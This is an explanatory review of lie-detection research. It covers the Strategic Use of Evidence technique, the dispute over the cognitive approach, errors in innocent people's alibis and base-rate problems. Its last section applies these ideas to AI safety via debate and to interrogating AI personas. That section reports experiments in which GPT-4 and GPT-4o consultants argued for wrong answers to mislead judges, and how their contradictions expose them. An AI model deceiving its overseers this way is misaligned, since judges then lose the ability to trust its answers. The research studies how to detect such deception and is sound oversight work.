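Experienced interviewers may also do well without this training. In *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm*, 11 experienced officers interviewed 234 men, some of whom had cheated while solving problems. The officers used three interviewing styles, one of which focused on evidence, and classified more than 90% of the men correctly. But 74 of the men admitted to cheating, which made the officers' task easier. Among the other 160, the officers were right about 140, or 87.5%. Even this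 figure could overstate the officers' skill if most of the 160 were innocent, because an officer could then do well by believing everyone who did not confess.

### Practising on simulated suspects

Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects to Train Strategic Use*, tested whether people could learn SUE by practising on an AI system. They recruited 78 interviewers and 78 mock suspects in China, none of them professionals. Every suspect's background story said they had left a backpack at a train station. The liars' backpack contained explosives, while the truth tellers had left theirs by accident. The interviewers had three pieces of evidence, including footage of the suspect carrying the bag at the station.

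A third of the interviewers received no training, and another third received written and video instruction in SUE. The rest received the same instruction and also questioned two simulated suspects, run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and got feedback after each interview. Every interviewer then questioned one human suspect by video call for up to ten minutes.

| Training | Average conflicts with the evidence: liars | Average conflicts with the evidence: truth tellers | Liars judged correctly | Truth tellers judged correctly | Total accuracy |
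|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.4 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46% |
| Instruction | 4.5 | 0.8 | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 62% |
| Instruction and practice | 4.5 | 0.2 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88% |

Interviewers who received instruction drew out three times as many conflicts from liars as untrained interviewers did, and practice did not raise the number further. Li and colleagues counted evasive answers such as "I can't remember exactly" as conflicts. Yet the instructed interviewers caught only one more liar than the untrained ones. Accuracy rose mainly because the trained interviewers accused fewer innocent people. The untrained interviewers disbelieved 10 of the 13 truth tellers, perhaps because the footage from the station sounded incriminating in itself.

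Li and colleagues suggest that practice gave the interviewers a clear idea of how a liar behaves, and that the honest suspects did not behave that way. Both simulated suspects always lied, and were instructed to omit or deny facts until the interviewer presented strong evidence. Interviewers who learn to expect this behaviour may misjudge a liar who makes early admissions or an honest suspect who is frightened and evasive.

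The benefit of practice is also uncertain. Interviewers who practised were significantly more accurate than untrained ones, but their advantage over those who received only instruction fell just short of significance (*p* = .055), and they had about half an hour more training than that group. Li and colleagues found no evidence that trained interviewers judged better because they more often disclosed evidence in steps or because they relied more on inconsistencies, although the study's measure of reliance was crude. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that better use of inconsistency explains the improvement.

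### The dispute over the cognitive approach

In *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, Vrij, Fisher and Blank pooled research on whether methods such as imposing mental load and asking unexpected questions improve accuracy. Fourteen of the studies directly compared these methods with a standard interview.

| | Standard approach | Cognitive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 57% | 67% |
| Lies | 47% | 67% |
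| Total | 56% | 71% |

The total of 71% cannot be the average of 67% and 67%, so the three rows are presumably based on partly different sets of results. The improvement is still 15 percentage points, whether calculated from the totals or from the average of the figures for truths and lies.

Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the data and argued that three faults had inflated the apparent benefit. They said that Vrij, Fisher and Blank had confounded different outcome measures. For example, an average that mixes people's accuracy with a statistical equation's accuracy describes neither. The meta-analysis, they said, also benefited from unusual control groups and used unreliable data.

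A control group that does unusually badly can make a technique look better than it is. In the 2007 experiment on telling a story backwards, for example, much of the apparent benefit arose because the officers who watched normal interviews did worse than people usually do.

The original researchers' reply, *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, rejects all three criticisms. It argues that the averaging was a statistical choice, not a confound, and that whether a control group is aberrant depends on the benchmark and the type of analysis. It also points out that Levine and colleagues, like the original researchers, found a modest improvement. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the approach helps and how well the original analysis supports it.

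*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) pooled results on how well people judge interviews that use these methods, which is more useful for a human judge to know.

| Estimate | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All observers | 60.0% | 56.4% to 63.5% |
| All observers, corrected for publication bias | 55.0% | 48.8% to 61.2% |
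| Naive observers | 52.4% | 48.8% to 55.9% |
| Informed observers | 75.8% | 71.5% to 79.9% |

Researchers tell informed observers which cues to look for, while naive observers have to rely on their own ideas. The average accuracy of 60% combines both groups, so it describes neither and depends on how many studies of each kind researchers have done. Correcting for publication bias lowers it to 55%, about the usual accuracy in ordinary interviews.

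### Why informing observers might matter

Naive observers did little better than chance even though the interviewers used methods meant to expose liars. If the interviews they judged contained cues as strong as those the informed observers used, the naive observers must have missed or misread them. This is a problem for the simplest version of Hartwig and Bond's argument, in which stronger cues are enough to make observers more accurate.

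The lens model suggests an explanation. It multiplies the strength of a cue by how much the judge uses it, so strengthening a cue does little for a judge who does not use it. For example, the observers who did well at judging interrupted pairs of suspects knew that liars often repeat a partner's last words. Someone who does not know this has little reason to find a repeated phrase suspicious. Telling observers about a cue that barely exists in ordinary interviews would not help them much either.

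The 23-point gap between naive and informed observers is too large to be chance, but it may overstate how much the information helps. Mac Giolla and Luke compared results across studies, and the naive and informed observers often judged different interviews. Researchers may be more likely to inform observers when they have already found a strong cue. They may also take the cue from the same interviews that the observers judge, in which case some of the cue's apparent strength could be luck. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive the information and showed everyone the same new interviews would avoid both problems.

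Publication bias could inflate the figure for informed observers in particular, because a study in which they reach 80% is easier to publish than one in which they perform at chance. The correction to 55% applies to all observers together, so it does not show how far the informed figure of 76% should fall.

The results also varied considerably between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The confidence interval of 71.5% to 79.9% is for the average, and a particular interview method could give much better or worse results. The studies used various methods and cues, so a detective cannot assume that telling her colleagues to watch for contradictions will make them right three times out of four.

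When liars are rare, even informed observers would often be wrong when they judge that someone is lying. If an observer judges 76% of both truths and lies correctly, a verdict of "lie" has a diagnostic value of about 3.2, meaning that liars receive it about 3.2 times as often as truth-tellers do. If one suspect in five is lying, that verdict raises the probability that a suspect is lying from 20% to only about 44%.

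### Uninstructed readers who did well

People already treat contradictions, unlike repeated phrases, as a sign of lying, so naive observers might do well if an interview made contradictions common in liars and easy to see. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) unexpectedly found this result in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*.

Masip and colleagues gave 475 psychology students and 142 Spanish police officers the transcripts of 12 suspects each, half of them liars. The transcripts came from the team's earlier experiment, in which 48 students answered the same 16 questions twice, a week apart, about office tasks that only the innocent half had done.

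Some readers received no advice about how to judge. Others counted repeated answers, evasive answers or both, and compared the result with a cut-off the researchers supplied. One group received the correct answers and counted how many the suspect got right.

| What readers used | Students' accuracy | Officers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of all answers | 65% | 60% |
| Consistency of answers about central matters | 74% | 72% |
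| Their own judgment | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers together | 88% | 93% |
| The correct answers | 99% | 99% |

The uninstructed readers did far better than the naive observers in Mac Giolla and Luke's meta-analysis, and better than the readers who counted consistent answers to all 16 questions. The readers who counted recognised almost 70% of the lies but were worse at recognising truths, because they found many inconsistencies in honest suspects' answers about minor details. Masip and colleagues could not explain why this group found more of these inconsistencies than the original coders had.

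About 90% of the uninstructed students said they had compared the two interviews, and 35% mentioned that a suspect did not know the answers. Many also cited doubt, confidence or the amount of detail, so their success did not come from inconsistency alone. While 59% gave consistency as a reason for believing a suspect, 12% gave it as a reason for calling one a liar.

The layout of the transcripts probably helped. Each question had a short answer, and the suspect's replies from both interviews appeared side by side, so a reader could easily see when a suspect had named a different task in the second interview. In most experiments, observers have to remember earlier remarks while listening to later ones, or see only one interview.

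The 22 interviewers who had questioned these suspects did much worse, judging only 54% of cases correctly. They recognised 71% of the truths and 40% of the lies. Masip and colleagues point out that no interviewer questioned the same suspect twice, so none of them could compare the two sets of answers. The interviewers were also busy asking questions, and could see the suspects' behaviour, which is often less informative than their words. This result need not conflict with the success of the SUE-trained interviewers in 2006, who could compare their suspects' statements with evidence they already held.

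The readers also had an advantage that a detective would usually lack. Every suspect gave essentially the same alibi, and the honest ones described the same room and tasks, so after several transcripts a reader could have learned what a truthful answer looked like. Only 12 of the 81 uninstructed students reported comparing suspects, and accuracy was still about 75% without them. But this check is not decisive, because Hartwig and Bond found that people do not always know what influences their judgments. An experiment in which each reader saw only one suspect would be more convincing.

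All the readers judged transcripts from the same 48 suspects, and the officers saw only 12 of them. Having many readers makes the estimates precise for those transcripts, but does little to show how readers would do with other suspects. The researchers had also calculated the cut-offs from these suspects' answers, which may have inflated the results of the readers who used them. The uninstructed readers had no cut-offs, so their 76% could not have been inflated in this way.

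Masip and colleagues consider the method too untested for police use. The readers who had the correct answers were almost never wrong, but police would have to find out what an honest person would have seen and remembered. The event would also have to resemble the office tasks, where someone who was there could answer nearly every question.

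## Honest mistakes, prepared liars and real interviews

The honest students in Masip and colleagues' experiment described tasks they had done in one office on the day of the first interview. The police may ask an innocent suspect about an afternoon several weeks ago when nothing memorable happened to him. He can make honest mistakes about it, and a guilty suspect who has prepared well can describe much of it accurately.

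### How innocent people get their alibis wrong

Five days after a man raped Jennifer Thompson, detectives asked Ronald Cotton where he had been at the time. He said he had been with friends. After talking to his mother, he realised that he had mixed up two weekends and had been asleep on her couch. His mistaken alibi probably made him look dishonest. He was convicted, but DNA testing eventually cleared him.

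Strange, Dysart and Loftus (2014), in *Why errors in alibis are not necessarily evidence of guilt*, tested how common such mistakes are. They asked 70 students to imagine that the police suspected them of a crime, and to write down truthfully what they had done during a six-hour period three weeks earlier. The students then spent a week looking for evidence of what they had really done, such as receipts or work records, and gave their alibis again. On average, only 53% of the details were consistent between the two versions.

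| Part of the alibi | Consistent | Partly consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was there | 49% | 27% | 23% |
| Where the student was | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| What the student did | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| When it happened | 34% | 22% | 44% |

One student described getting ready for the first day of a new job, working until six and buying doughnuts on the way home. The job started a week later. At the first session, students whose alibis would later change were no less confident than the others. The difference in confidence appeared only after the students had checked their alibis, so an interviewer cannot tell which alibis will change by asking suspects how sure they are.

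Some of the inconsistency in these figures consists of omissions, because the students' second accounts were shorter (9.7 details on average, compared with 13.4). The students also had instructions to correct their mistakes, and Strange and colleagues had no record of what the students had really done. Researchers in another study tracked the locations of 51 volunteers for a month, so they could check the volunteers' memories against a record. The volunteers were wrong about where they had been roughly 36% of the time, even though they only had to choose among four places, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Faulty Memories of Our Past Whereabouts*.

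*Memory Errors in Alibi Generation* (Crozier, Strange and Loftus, 2017) explains where such errors come from. People store few details of ordinary days, and they sometimes combine real details from two different days. They also fill gaps with what they usually do. Someone asked where he was at 9.05 one morning two weeks ago may say he was at work, forgetting that he was late that day and stuck in traffic.

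The accuracy of an alibi also depends on how the question is worded. Crozier and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people's alibis were accurate 45% of the time when researchers prompted them with a place, but only 13% when the prompt was a time. Police usually ask about a time, because they know when the crime happened. An interviewer using SUE also has a reason to avoid naming the place, since doing so could reveal what evidence she has. She may therefore withhold the cue that would help an innocent suspect most.

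Suppose the innocent Martin went back to the office for his umbrella on Tuesday but remembers doing it on Monday. He tells the detective that he did not return on Tuesday, and the door log contradicts him. Because the detective disclosed the log only after hearing his account, Martin's mistake about the date looks like the kind of contradiction that the technique is designed to draw out of liars.

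He may not be able to repair the damage by correcting himself, even if the correction strengthens his alibi. In a study that Crozier and colleagues cite, college students and law enforcement officers rated how believable alibis were on a scale from 1 to 9. An unchanged alibi scored 6.59, one that became weaker scored 3.01, and one that became stronger scored 3.18. People were more forgiving of a suspect who had lied at first to hide something salacious than of one who had made a mistake.

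### Innocent suspects with secrets, and misleading evidence

Some innocent suspects lie. A man who was near the scene of a murder because he was buying drugs has a good reason to deny being there. Clemens and Grolig (2019), in *Innocent of the crime under investigation*, studied this with 94 participants, all innocent of a staged crime but present at the scene around the time it happened. Half had gone there for a lawful purpose and half for an unlawful one. Honesty was the most common strategy in both groups, but 26.1% of those with an unlawful purpose said their strategy was to deceive the interviewer.

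The participants who had done something unlawful contradicted the evidence significantly more when the interviewer used SUE than when she did not. As intended, the technique exposed people who were hiding something, but they were hiding a different act from the one under investigation. A contradiction can show that a suspect is concealing his presence without showing why.

Police Chief Magazine's *A Paradigm Shift in Science-Based Interviewing* is more optimistic. It describes SUE as eliciting false denials from guilty suspects and true ones from innocent people. It also cites 2018 studies in which jurors were about as likely to convict defendants who had contradicted the evidence as those who had confessed, and concludes that investigators who obtain such contradictions may not need a confession. Clemens and Grolig's result makes that conclusion dangerous when the suspect may have been hiding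 something else.

The evidence may also be wrong or misleading. According to Crozier and colleagues, the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people, has found faulty eyewitness testimony in more than 70% of its DNA exonerations. An innocent man who truthfully says he was at home will contradict a witness who mistakenly identified him.

Even a small risk of misleading evidence can make a contradiction much weaker evidence of guilt. In the earlier invented example, 70% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones denied going back to the office, so a denial had a diagnostic value of 7. Suppose the log is misleading for one in five of the innocent people it points to, perhaps because a colleague borrowed their card. These people all truthfully deny going back, and 10% of the other innocent suspects deny it out of forgetfulness or fear. In total, 28%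 of innocent suspects contradict the log, and the diagnostic value falls to 2.5.

One in five is plausible even for an electronic record that is nearly always right, because few innocent people have any reason to enter an office at the time of a theft. Misleading entries will therefore make up a larger share of the entries that point to innocent people than of the log as a whole.

*Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* warns that telling an alibi witness about misleading evidence can contaminate or weaken the witness's memory. If the detective tells Ruth that the log places Martin at the office at 6.40, Ruth may begin to doubt that he was with her all evening. The detective cannot then interview her again as if she had never heard about the log.

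### What a prepared liar can do

A liar who plans ahead for several interviews can invent a description or give a short denial. A denial gives an interviewer less to check, but research that Dianiska and Meissner review suggests that the liar is more likely to forget having made it, because inventing a description takes more effort. Repeating a denial makes it easier to remember.

A liar can also base a story on something that really happened. Deeb's *(In)consistencies as cues to deception* tested how much this helps. All 144 participants visited a restaurant for either ten minutes or 30 seconds, and later used the visit as their alibi in two interviews. During the interviews, they had to mark what they remembered on a plan of the room. Before committing a staged crime, some liars learned about this task and could prepare for it.

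The forewarned liars gave more details than the truth tellers or the other liars, including minor details that most people would not notice. These extra minor details were especially common among those who had spent ten minutes in the restaurant. But the groups did not differ in consistency. Deeb concludes that familiarity with the setting seems to help both liars and truth tellers give consistent accounts.

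Liars find it harder to be consistent in every way at once. In another of Deeb's experiments, 150 people were interviewed twice about two events. The second interviewer asked some of them specific questions, either about one event at a time or about both together. Liars repeated fewer details between interviews than truth tellers did, especially when the questions covered both events, but they were more consistent within a statement. Deeb argues that when liars try to maintain one kind of consistency, they either fail or become less consistent in another way, so investigators should look at all the kinds together.

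A liar who knows how SUE works could admit every fact the interviewer might have evidence for and offer a harmless explanation. *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) tested whether guilty suspects do this. The researchers described the technique to some participants before the interview. Guilty participants who received this information planned differently and were more forthcoming than those who did not, but the change was fairly small, and they remained less forthcoming than innocent participants.

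They have good reasons to be cautious. A thief who admits going back to the office gives the detective a fact she may not have been able to prove. He does not know how much evidence she has, so he can admit too much as easily as too little. In the invented example, suppose that forewarning reduces the share of guilty suspects who deny being at the office from 70% to 50%, while innocent suspects behave as before. The diagnostic value of a denial falls from 7 to 5, and the value of an admission as a sign of honesty falls proportionally more, from 3 to 1.8. Forewarning therefore weakens the detective's reason to trust suspects who admit being there more than her reason to distrust those who deny it.

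The experiment gave participants information about the technique but not practice in resisting it. A professional criminal who had been through several such interviews might adapt better, and the small effect of forewarning does not rule this out.

### When most of the people questioned are innocent

The best results for SUE come from experiments in which about half of the suspects are lying. In a 2006 study by Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees who had been taught the technique correctly judged 85.7% of liars and 85% of truth tellers. Suppose that interviewers with the same accuracy question 1,000 people, 100 of whom are lying. They accuse about 86 of the liars, but they also accuse 135 (15%) of the 900 truth tellers. Only 86 of the 221 accusations, or 39%, are right.

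| Liars among 1,000 people | Liars accused | Truth tellers accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 429 | 75 | 85% |
| 200 | 171 | 120 | 59% |
| 100 | 86 | 135 | 39% |
| 10 | 9 | 149 | 5% |

The interviewers are much more reliable when they clear someone. With 100 liars among the 1,000, they clear 765 truth tellers and 14 liars, so about 98% of the people they clear are telling the truth. A contradiction can therefore be a reason to investigate further even when it is a poor reason to accuse someone.

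The figure of 39% is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 18 of 21 liars and 17 of 20 truth tellers, so the false-accusation rate of 15% comes from three people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the accuracy for liars is unchanged, about 75% of the accusations would be right at the low end of that interval and about 20% at the high end.

One liar in ten is a reasonable starting point if, for example, the detective questions all ten employees who could have reached Elena's desk. If the detective already has evidence that points to Martin, the probability that he is guilty is higher from the start. But she must not count the door log as two independent pieces of evidence. It makes her suspect Martin before the interview, and it makes his denial look like a lie during the interview. If a colleague borrowed his card, both reasons for suspicion disappear.

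### Do student volunteers behave like real suspects?

In most of this research, researchers instruct students to lie about something trivial. A real suspect decides whether to lie, and may go to prison if he isn't believed. He has more reason than a student to prepare and to be afraid, and either preparation or fear could change how often he contradicts himself.

People may judge real lies better than laboratory ones. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which experienced officers judged clips from real suspect interviews, where the stakes were high and researchers knew who was lying. The officers were right 72% of the time over four tests, compared with the 50% to 60% typical of such experiments. But researchers can use only cases where the truth is known, and these may include unusually poor liars. The 72% figure also does not show how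 much the officers relied on contradictions.

The objection has a better answer in the case of SUE, which depends on what a suspect thinks the interviewer knows. A student who has taken a wallet and a burglar who has emptied a safe both have to guess whether a camera recorded them. Higher stakes could make the burglar deny more, because he has more to lose by admitting anything, or deny less, because being caught in a lie would do him more harm. The size of the effect could therefore change outside the laboratory, but the objection gives no strong reason to expect the effect to disappear.

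A more serious problem is that experiments on SUE probably underestimate how often innocent suspects contradict the evidence. The innocent participants in a mock-crime experiment have usually carried out an unusual errand for the researchers, at most a week before the interview, and they know which event the questions will be about. The students in Strange and colleagues' study had to account for an ordinary afternoon three weeks earlier, and many got it wrong. If one person in ten were lying and the trained interviewers' false-accusation rate rose from 15% to 30%, only 24% of their accusations would be right.

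### Research with working investigators

Walsh and Bull (2015), in *Interviewing suspects*, note that studies of how investigators perform in interviews remain sparse. Field studies in England and Wales have generally found that interviewing improved after a prescribed framework was introduced more than 20 years earlier. Granhag and colleagues report that other research on real interviews has found that disclosing evidence is very common and happens at every stage. These studies describe what interviewers do, but finding out from real cases whether contradictions identify the guilty is much harder.

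Convictions cannot show whether suspects who contradict the evidence are more likely to be guilty. If jurors treat such a contradiction almost like a confession, they will convict some suspects because of it. A researcher who then uses the conviction as proof of guilt will find that contradictions predict guilt, even if some of those convicted were innocent.

In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues (2023) combined laboratory findings with practical experience of homicide and robbery investigations to develop a method that gives disclosure a different purpose. The interviewer uses disclosure to test how reliable the evidence is, as well as to explore conflicts with the suspect's account. She arranges the evidence by how close it places the suspect to the main scene and discloses it gradually, starting with the most distant.

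In an article for CREST, three of the developers give the example of an envelope stolen from a mailroom. A witness saw someone who matched the suspect's description touching the mailbox. As with the Evidence Framing Matrix, the interviewer starts vaguely and works towards the witness's exact claim. At first she says only that she has information that the suspect was on the second floor. After reaching the witness's claim, she moves on to camera footage of him leaving the floor with an envelope. At each step she looks for plausible explanations and can stop to explore a new admission.

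The preparation also protects against some of the errors that make innocent people look guilty. As in SUE, interviewers consider the limits of each piece of evidence. They also separate evidence they have examined from evidence they only hope to have, such as a DNA sample that a laboratory has not yet processed. If Martin said he had lent his card to a colleague, the detective would check this before treating his denial as a lie.

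Oleszkiewicz and colleagues tested a two-day training course by having American investigators interview mock suspects before and after it. After the training, the investigators bluffed less, made fewer accusations and asked fewer leading questions. They obtained more statements that reliably conflicted with the evidence, and their questions were less likely to contaminate those statements. A suspect answering a misleading question may contradict the evidence only because he has misunderstood the interviewer.

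The test involved real investigators but not real suspects. It compared the same people before and after training, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from that of practice. One of the developers, the retired detective Matthew Jones, runs a company that provides interview training, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The developers put less emphasis on judging whether a suspect is lying, because doing so may do little to establish the facts of a case.

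## How AI debaters are questioned and why they contradict themselves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a less knowledgeable judge. Developers often train a system by asking people which of its answers are good. When a task is too complicated for people to judge directly, this method can reward answers that merely sound right.

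In the original version of AI debate, the debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once the opponent has pointed it out, not find it in a long argument. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debaters' statements, and sometimes short quotations from a source that only the debaters have read.

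In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain that debate should encourage honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also note that under the original proposal, judges would automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. A judge following that rule has to know what counts as being caught, and a contradiction is an obvious candidate.

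### Two ways of questioning a debater

In the simpler method, the judge questions the debaters between rounds and can ask them to explain a claim, answer an objection or quote more of the source. Michael and colleagues adopted this method after pilot debates in which judges could not ask questions and sometimes stayed confused about basic points. Its weakness is that debaters have seen the whole debate so far when they answer, so they can choose whichever answer suits their current argument.

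In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination that removes this advantage. A debater questions a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate, so the copy cannot tailor its answer to that part.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three primes lie between 1 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Both statements are true if "between" includes the end points, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. If its opponent objects to the double counting, the debater can say that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5. If its opponent objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, the debater can say that 5 counts too.

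The honest debater therefore asks a copy of its opponent, taken from the moment the opponent made the argument, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy does not know which objection is coming. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the total. If it says no, the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10. If the opponent later gives a different answer from its copy, the honest debater can show the judge both answers. The nearest equivalents in a police interview are questioning two suspects separately and asking about the evidence before disclosing it.

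Under cross-examination, a copy can avoid committing itself by saying that the question is badly framed, and the judge then has to decide whether the question was fair. The honest debater also has to know what to ask. Michael and colleagues describe a problem from the same line of research, in which a dishonest debater's argument has so many steps that neither side can say where the mistake is.

Barnes and Christiano developed cross-examination in small trials on physics puzzles, with people as debaters. People cannot be copied, so the rules sent the debate back to the earlier round, where the debater had to commit to an answer before the debate continued. The trials did not compare judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination, so the argument for it is mainly theoretical.

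### Experiments in which judges asked questions

Michael and colleagues also used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. Two debaters had read a science fiction story, and the judge had not. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other a wrong one. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge questioned the debaters, said how likely each answer was, and then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team.

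For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers ran both procedures with people and with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in a similar position to a judge questioning a consultant.

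| Who argued | Procedure | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant when people did the arguing (*p* = .04), but there was no clear difference when GPT-4 did. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges became confident when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but stayed doubtful when they found nothing wrong. Newer models may be much better at keeping a false story straight, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

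The participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong and exchange advice about questioning. One tip was to ask a consultant to expand particular quotations or to quote parts of the story it had not mentioned, because having to explain these passages could make a dishonest consultant contradict itself. Another was to suggest an account that supported the other answer, because the consultant would then look harder for evidence against it and might expose a lie. Judges could also ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, which sometimes revealed the correct answer.

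Much of this advice resembles the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, since it gets the consultant to make claims that the judge can compare with the text. But the judge does not hold the evidence and has to get it from the consultant. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Judges in Michael and colleagues' study usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers had not told them to punish lies heavily. This sometimes led judges to the wrong answer. Some honest debaters, who were defending the correct answer, had misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. In other cases, a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied.

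Of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, about two (8%) went wrong partly because the honest debater was caught saying something false. In about nine (38%), the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Judges therefore erred more often through inattention than by overreacting to a falsehood. These figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they do not show how often judges were right to rule against a debater they had caught. The researchers also did not count contradictions separately from other falsehoods.

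Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

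Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Being able to ask questions did little to protect judges from a consultant who was wrong. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49%.

Some of debate's advantage may come from the choice of judges. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges also had more practice. Judges' accuracy before the sessions was similar for both procedures, which suggests the debate judges did not know much more about the claims. They may, however, have been better at questioning.

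Rahman and colleagues also used two AI models to identify how the debaters tried to persuade the judges. Both models found that debaters appealed to conflicting evidence in the debates on about 67% of claims, but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. This may be because GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself, or because its opponent missed the contradictions. The figures show how often debaters used each method, not whether it convinced the judges.

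No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to record whether judges noticed a debater's contradictions or relied on them, although one may exist because the literature is growing fast. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports judges' overall accuracy, which does not show whether a judge overlooked contradictions, gave them too much weight or decided on other grounds. In one of its comparisons, debate raised the accuracy of the model GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85% to 90%. The accuracy of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from about 85% to 79%, but that change was not statistically significant (*p* = .068).

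### Interrogating AI personas

Researchers have measured contradictions more directly in AI personas, which are language models that play a particular person, such as a patient or a survey respondent. Kim, Im and colleagues developed an automated interrogation for these personas in *PICON* (2026). They took its principles from a declassified CIA report on the Hungarian secret police, who asked connected follow-up questions, confronted people with outside facts and made them repeat their accounts.

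An AI questioner first asks ten basic questions about matters such as year of birth, work and children. It then asks 40 more, each based on earlier answers. Along the way, it searches the web for the places and organisations the persona mentions, and asks whether the results refer to the same ones. Finally, it repeats the ten basic questions. Another AI model reads the record and scores three kinds of consistency:

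- Internal consistency is whether an answer conflicts with any earlier answer, so it corresponds to within-statement consistency in a police interview.
- External consistency is whether claims conflict with facts found on the web, so it is a form of statement-evidence consistency.
- Retest consistency is whether the persona gives the same answers to the ten repeated questions.

A persona that refuses to answer cannot contradict itself. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the share of answers without a contradiction, *N*, with the share of questions that the persona really answers, *C*:

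internal consistency = 2*NC*/(*N* + *C*)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. The external score similarly combines the share of claims that web evidence does not refute with how often the persona makes a checkable claim.

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight groups and gave 63 people the same interview about their own lives. No group matched the people on the three scores combined, but several did better on individual measures.

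| | Answers without a contradiction | Questions answered | Internal consistency | Retest consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Li et al. | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
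| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the people did, but all five answered fewer questions. Consistent LLM, for example, had few contradictions because it rarely gave a relevant answer. The guilty students in Masip and colleagues' experiment also gave many empty answers, which were a better sign of guilt than their contradictions. A judge who counts only contradictions would overrate both the students and the personas.

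The evaluator also found contradictions in the answers of people whom the researchers had asked to answer sincerely. Their score of 0.94 means that it found one in about 6% of answers, or roughly three per interview. Some of these may be the evaluator's mistakes, because it agreed with human markers slightly less than the markers agreed with one another. The human retest score was also a little too low, because the evaluator counted replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

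PICon compares AI systems with people, not honest AI systems with dishonest ones, so it cannot show how much more often a debater contradicts itself when it defends a wrong answer. But it provides some evidence about what causes the contradictions.

### Why a language model contradicts itself

A language model can contradict itself for at least five reasons, and most of them can also affect a debater defending the correct answer.

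The simplest reason AI debaters contradict themselves is chance. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from many possibilities with different probabilities. Developers usually leave some randomness in this choice, called sampling, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of giving a stray answer under cross-examination. An opponent that puts the same question to 20 copies has a 64% chance of getting at least one stray answer, which it can show the judge as a contradiction.

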